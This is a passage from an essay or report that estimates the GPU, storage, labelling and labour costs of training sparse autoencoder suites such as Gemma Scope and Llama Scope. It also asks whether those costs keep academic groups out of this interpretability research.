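**A sweep at one layer.** A group studying one layer of Llama 3.1 8B might train five dictionaries of 131,072 latents on the residual stream halfway through the model, each at a different sparsity level. With eight billion tokens, training takes 179 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation and harvesting activations takes 39, for a total cost of $650. If the dictionaries don't share activations, harvesting takes 194 GPU-hours and the total cost rises to about $1,100. In the smaller version, which takes less than a day, all five dictionaries fit on a single 80-gigabyte card at full precision, so they can share a forward pass without being split between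 GPUs.

**Every layer and site.** Training one dictionary of 131,072 latents at each of Gemma 2 9B's 126 sites takes 4,100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation. Few groups could hold 126 wide dictionaries in memory at once, so the table assumes that the group works through the model one layer at a time and runs the text again for each layer. Harvesting activations this way adds about 2,000 GPU-hours, a third of the total, compared with 92 if one forward pass could serve every site.

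The smaller version costs $1,500, a twelfth as much. Its dictionaries have half as many latents and are trained on an eighth as many tokens. Narrower dictionaries don't make harvesting activations any cheaper, so harvesting accounts for almost half of the total. Groups could reduce the cost further by training several layers' dictionaries during each pass.

Google DeepMind put Gemma Scope's compute at over 20% of GPT-3's and about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. At 40% utilisation, these figures correspond to 44,000 and 46,000 GPU-hours respectively. Repeating the work on a machine with eight H100s would take almost eight months at that utilisation, or 21 months at 15%.

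A group that copied Google's method exactly would also need to store 20 pebibytes of activations. On Amazon's S3 that costs about $470,000 a month, more than three times the GPU bill, assuming $3 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation. Processing the models one layer at a time avoids this and adds only about $7,000 to the GPU bill.

### Failed runs, evaluation and hosting

These estimates assume that every run works the first time. In practice, a group has to find settings before it trains the suite, and it will lose some runs to bugs. Judging by the two comprehensive suites, the search for settings can be fairly small. Lieberum and colleagues used one learning rate for all their dictionaries, and the *Llama Scope* team did the same with a different value. Both teams rescaled activations to a standard size, which makes it easier to use one learning rate throughout.

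A trial of 30 short runs at one site, each with 65,536 latents and a billion tokens, takes about 65 GPU-hours on Gemma 2 9B at 40% utilisation if the runs share activations. It costs $190 at $3 per GPU-hour. Running the trial at 12 sites, to check different depths and all three kinds of activation, costs about $2,300.

Bugs are harder to budget for. The *Llama Scope* team tried to reproduce a version of TopK from OpenAI, got a much worse result than with its own version, and suspected a bug in its reproduction, which it left for later. The team also found that if K stays fixed from the start, some latents don't become active until about a third of the way through training. It solved this by starting with 4,096 active latents and reducing the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run. A group that didn't know this might stop a healthy run too early or pay to finish a bad one.

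Simple checks can catch some failures before they become expensive. The same team expected about 10% of latents to stay inactive over 100,000 tokens and wanted fewer than 2% to be active on more than 10% of tokens. Both percentages take seconds to calculate. Even so, it seems prudent to assume a group will have to repeat a quarter of its suite.

The cost of evaluation depends mostly on how much text a group uses. Measuring how well Gemma 2 9B's 126 dictionaries reconstruct activations on two million tokens each, the number Google DeepMind used in its tests, takes less than four GPU-hours. *Llama Scope* used 50 million tokens of held-out text. With that much text, testing the suite takes about 90 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation and costs $270 at $3 an hour, less than 2% of the cost of training. Benchmarks such as SAEBench include many more tests for each dictionary, so most groups would probably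 apply them to a sample of dictionaries.

Hosting costs even less. The suite's 124 billion parameters take up about 500 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Storing them on S3 costs less than $12 a month, and sites such as Hugging Face host public models for free.

### Labelling millions of latents

The suite for Gemma 2 9B has 16.5 million latents. Having a language model describe each one would cost $3,300 at the rate of $200 per million latents that Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI published in 2024. That rate seems realistic. If the model reads about a thousand tokens of examples for each description, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 100 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation to write a million descriptions, which would cost $290 at $3 an hour.

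Current prices may well be lower. According to Observer, Kress told investors that the price of tokens from AI services had fallen by nearly 60% between May and November 2026. If the cost of running open models fell by as much, $200 would become about $80. This estimate is rough because the rate was already two years old and Kress was describing the whole market.

Scoring the descriptions costs far more than writing them. At the rates in the 2025 study of language-specific concepts, describing every latent in the suite would cost about $150,000, and scoring the descriptions would cost another $1.4 million. A cheaper model would describe the same latents for $3,300, which matters because a small group can't afford to use an expensive commercial model on every latent.

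A research group doesn't have to describe every latent. To judge the quality of its dictionaries, *Llama Scope* used GPT-4o on a random sample of 128 latents from each of six SAEs, or 768 of the 21 million in the finished suite. It also reports that about 10% of the latents checked by hand made no sense. Describing and scoring a sample of that size costs about $70, even at the higher rate. The group can then describe other latents only when they come up in its research.

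For cheap suites, labelling can cost more than training. The smaller version for Gemma 2 9B has 8.3 million latents, and describing them at $200 per million costs about $1,700, slightly more than training the dictionaries at 40% utilisation. The cost of labelling is proportional to the number of latents but doesn't depend on the number of training tokens, so it takes up more of the budget when a group trains on less text. Training at several sparsity levels also multiplies the labelling cost. Gemma Scope has about 150 million latents across all its sparsity levels.

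### The people who do it

Author lists give a very rough idea of the labour involved. *Llama Scope* has 12 authors and the first Gemma Scope paper has ten, though some of them probably spent only part of their time on the project. One person did most of the work on the second Gemma Scope, but had colleagues' code and a working cluster to use.

EleutherAI and *Llama Scope* have both released their training software, which should save other groups months of work on buffers and splitting dictionaries across GPUs. But an engineer still has to adapt the software to a new model, monitor the runs, restart any that crash and investigate layers with unusual results. Three months seems a reasonable guess for a competent engineer covering one model, and a year for a project as large as Gemma Scope.

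The next table shows what the three-month project would cost at $3 per GPU-hour. The project covers every layer and site of Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 latents per dictionary, at 16-bit precision. The $10,000 a month for an engineer, including overheads, is an assumption, and industry salaries would be several times higher.

| Item | At 40% utilisation | At 15% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs and harvesting | $18,400 | $49,000 |
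| Trials at 12 sites | $2,300 | $6,200 |
| Repeating a quarter of the suite | $4,600 | $12,200 |
| Evaluation on 50 million tokens per dictionary | $300 | $700 |
| Descriptions at $200 per million latents | $3,300 | $3,300 |
| Hosting for a year | $100 | $100 |
| One engineer for three months | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $59,000 | $101,500 |

With efficient code, the engineer costs more than everything else combined, but at 15% utilisation the GPUs cost more than the engineer. Raising utilisation takes engineering time. Going from 15% to 40% saves about $42,000 on this project, which would pay for four months of an engineer's work at the assumed salary. For the smaller suite, the same improvement saves only about $2,500 on the final runs, so a group would do better to accept slow code.

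Many university groups won't see the $30,000 as a separate expense, since a doctoral student on an existing stipend often does the work. The student instead spends three months training a set of dictionaries, perhaps without getting a research result. That may deter people more than the price of the GPUs does.

### What universities have

GPU access varies so much between universities that an average would describe few of them. For example, one published SAE project ran on two A800s, while EleutherAI's transcoder work relied on donated compute.

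For a group with its own machines, time is a better measure than money. The next table shows how long the three largest projects would take on four A100s (a plausible share of a departmental cluster) and on one machine with eight H100s. It assumes the group has the GPUs to itself day and night, which is optimistic for shared equipment.

| Project | Four A100s, 40% | Four A100s, 15% | Eight H100s, 40% | Eight H100s, 15% |
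|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer and site, smaller version | 17 days | 45 days | 3 days | 7 days |
| Every layer and site, 131,072 latents | 7 months | 18 months | 32 days | 85 days |
| Repeat of Gemma Scope | 4 years | 11 years | 8 months | 21 months |

Almost any group that already does research on language models could train the smaller suite. A group that controls an eight-GPU machine could realistically train the wider one, but on four A100s it would take most of a year, during which nobody else could use them. Repeating Gemma Scope would be impractical on either setup.

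Groups that rent their GPUs face a similar divide. The free credits that cloud companies give academics are typically worth a few thousand dollars, enough for a sweep at one layer or the smaller suite. A research grant may be worth several hundred thousand dollars, but most of it goes to salaries. A group could spend $29,000 on the wider suite (the first total in the budget above, without the engineer) if the suite is central to the project and the group requested the money in its proposal. Few grants could cover $135,000 for GPUs, let alone $720,000.

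Academics can apply to national computing programmes for time on machines that could train a large suite. Isambard-AI, a public research supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GPUs of the same generation as the H100. Repeating Gemma Scope would take 45,000 GPU-hours, or about eight hours on the whole machine, and the wider suite for Gemma 2 9B would take a little over one hour. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers time on public machines and on hardware from private companies. Applicants compete with other fields for this time, so a proposal needs a stronger justification than wanting a complete set of dictionaries.

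### Does the cost keep academics out?

Lieberum and colleagues write that the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs limits research outside industry. They add that SAEs can be expensive and difficult to train, unlike earlier techniques such as probing, which fits a simple classifier to a model's activations. As evidence, they cite the size of their own project and how little earlier work went beyond one layer of a modern model.

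*Llama Scope*, published less than three months later, appears to reply directly. It argues in its appendix that generating activations during training suits academic research better than the laboratories' storage systems do, because one A100 is enough to train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model.

The two claims are compatible because Google DeepMind was describing a suite, while the *Llama Scope* team was describing the equipment needed for one SAE at a time. By the formulas, training one dictionary of 65,536 latents on a billion tokens, using activations from halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, takes about a day on an A100 at 40% utilisation. Training all 256 of *Llama Scope*'s dictionaries on a billion tokens each would take 14 months on the same card, with separate full forward passes for each dictionary. Nothing in the paper suggests that the team did this.

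The team acknowledges that generating activations on the fly repeats work, and estimates that it adds one to two times as much harvesting when several dictionaries share a position. That understates the extra computation for a suite. A laboratory that stores activations can collect them for all 128 positions in one pass, whereas 256 separate runs need 256 passes. Using one A100 this way therefore removes the need for a storage system but does little to reduce total computation.

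*Llama Scope* describes SAE training as resource-intensive and says its dictionaries were released partly so that other researchers wouldn't have to train their own.

Whether Google DeepMind was right depends on what a comprehensive suite has to include. One dictionary per site is enough for tracing circuits, the use that Lieberum and colleagues emphasise, and the smaller version of that costs $1,500 to $8,100. That is too little to explain why so few academic groups have trained a suite. More likely reasons are the engineering work, the small academic reward for it, and the option of downloading Gemma Scope or Llama Scope and starting research the same day.

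The claim holds for a suite with two widths and five sparsity levels on several models. It was somewhat stronger when Google DeepMind made it in the summer of 2024. An H100 then cost $4.44 an hour by SemiAnalysis's index, so repeating Gemma Scope at 40% utilisation would have cost about $200,000. The research on replay and low-precision training hadn't appeared yet, so an outside group had less reason to think a cheaper suite would be good enough.

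A group can download a suite of dictionaries only if one exists for its model or, in some cases, for a close relative. *Llama Scope* tested dictionaries trained on the residual stream of the Llama 3.1 8B base model in the chat version and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. For a different model family, a group has to pay for new dictionaries. To study this year's open models in the way that Gemma Scope allows for Gemma 2, it would still have to pay a six-figure sum, unless the developer or a national computing centre covers it.
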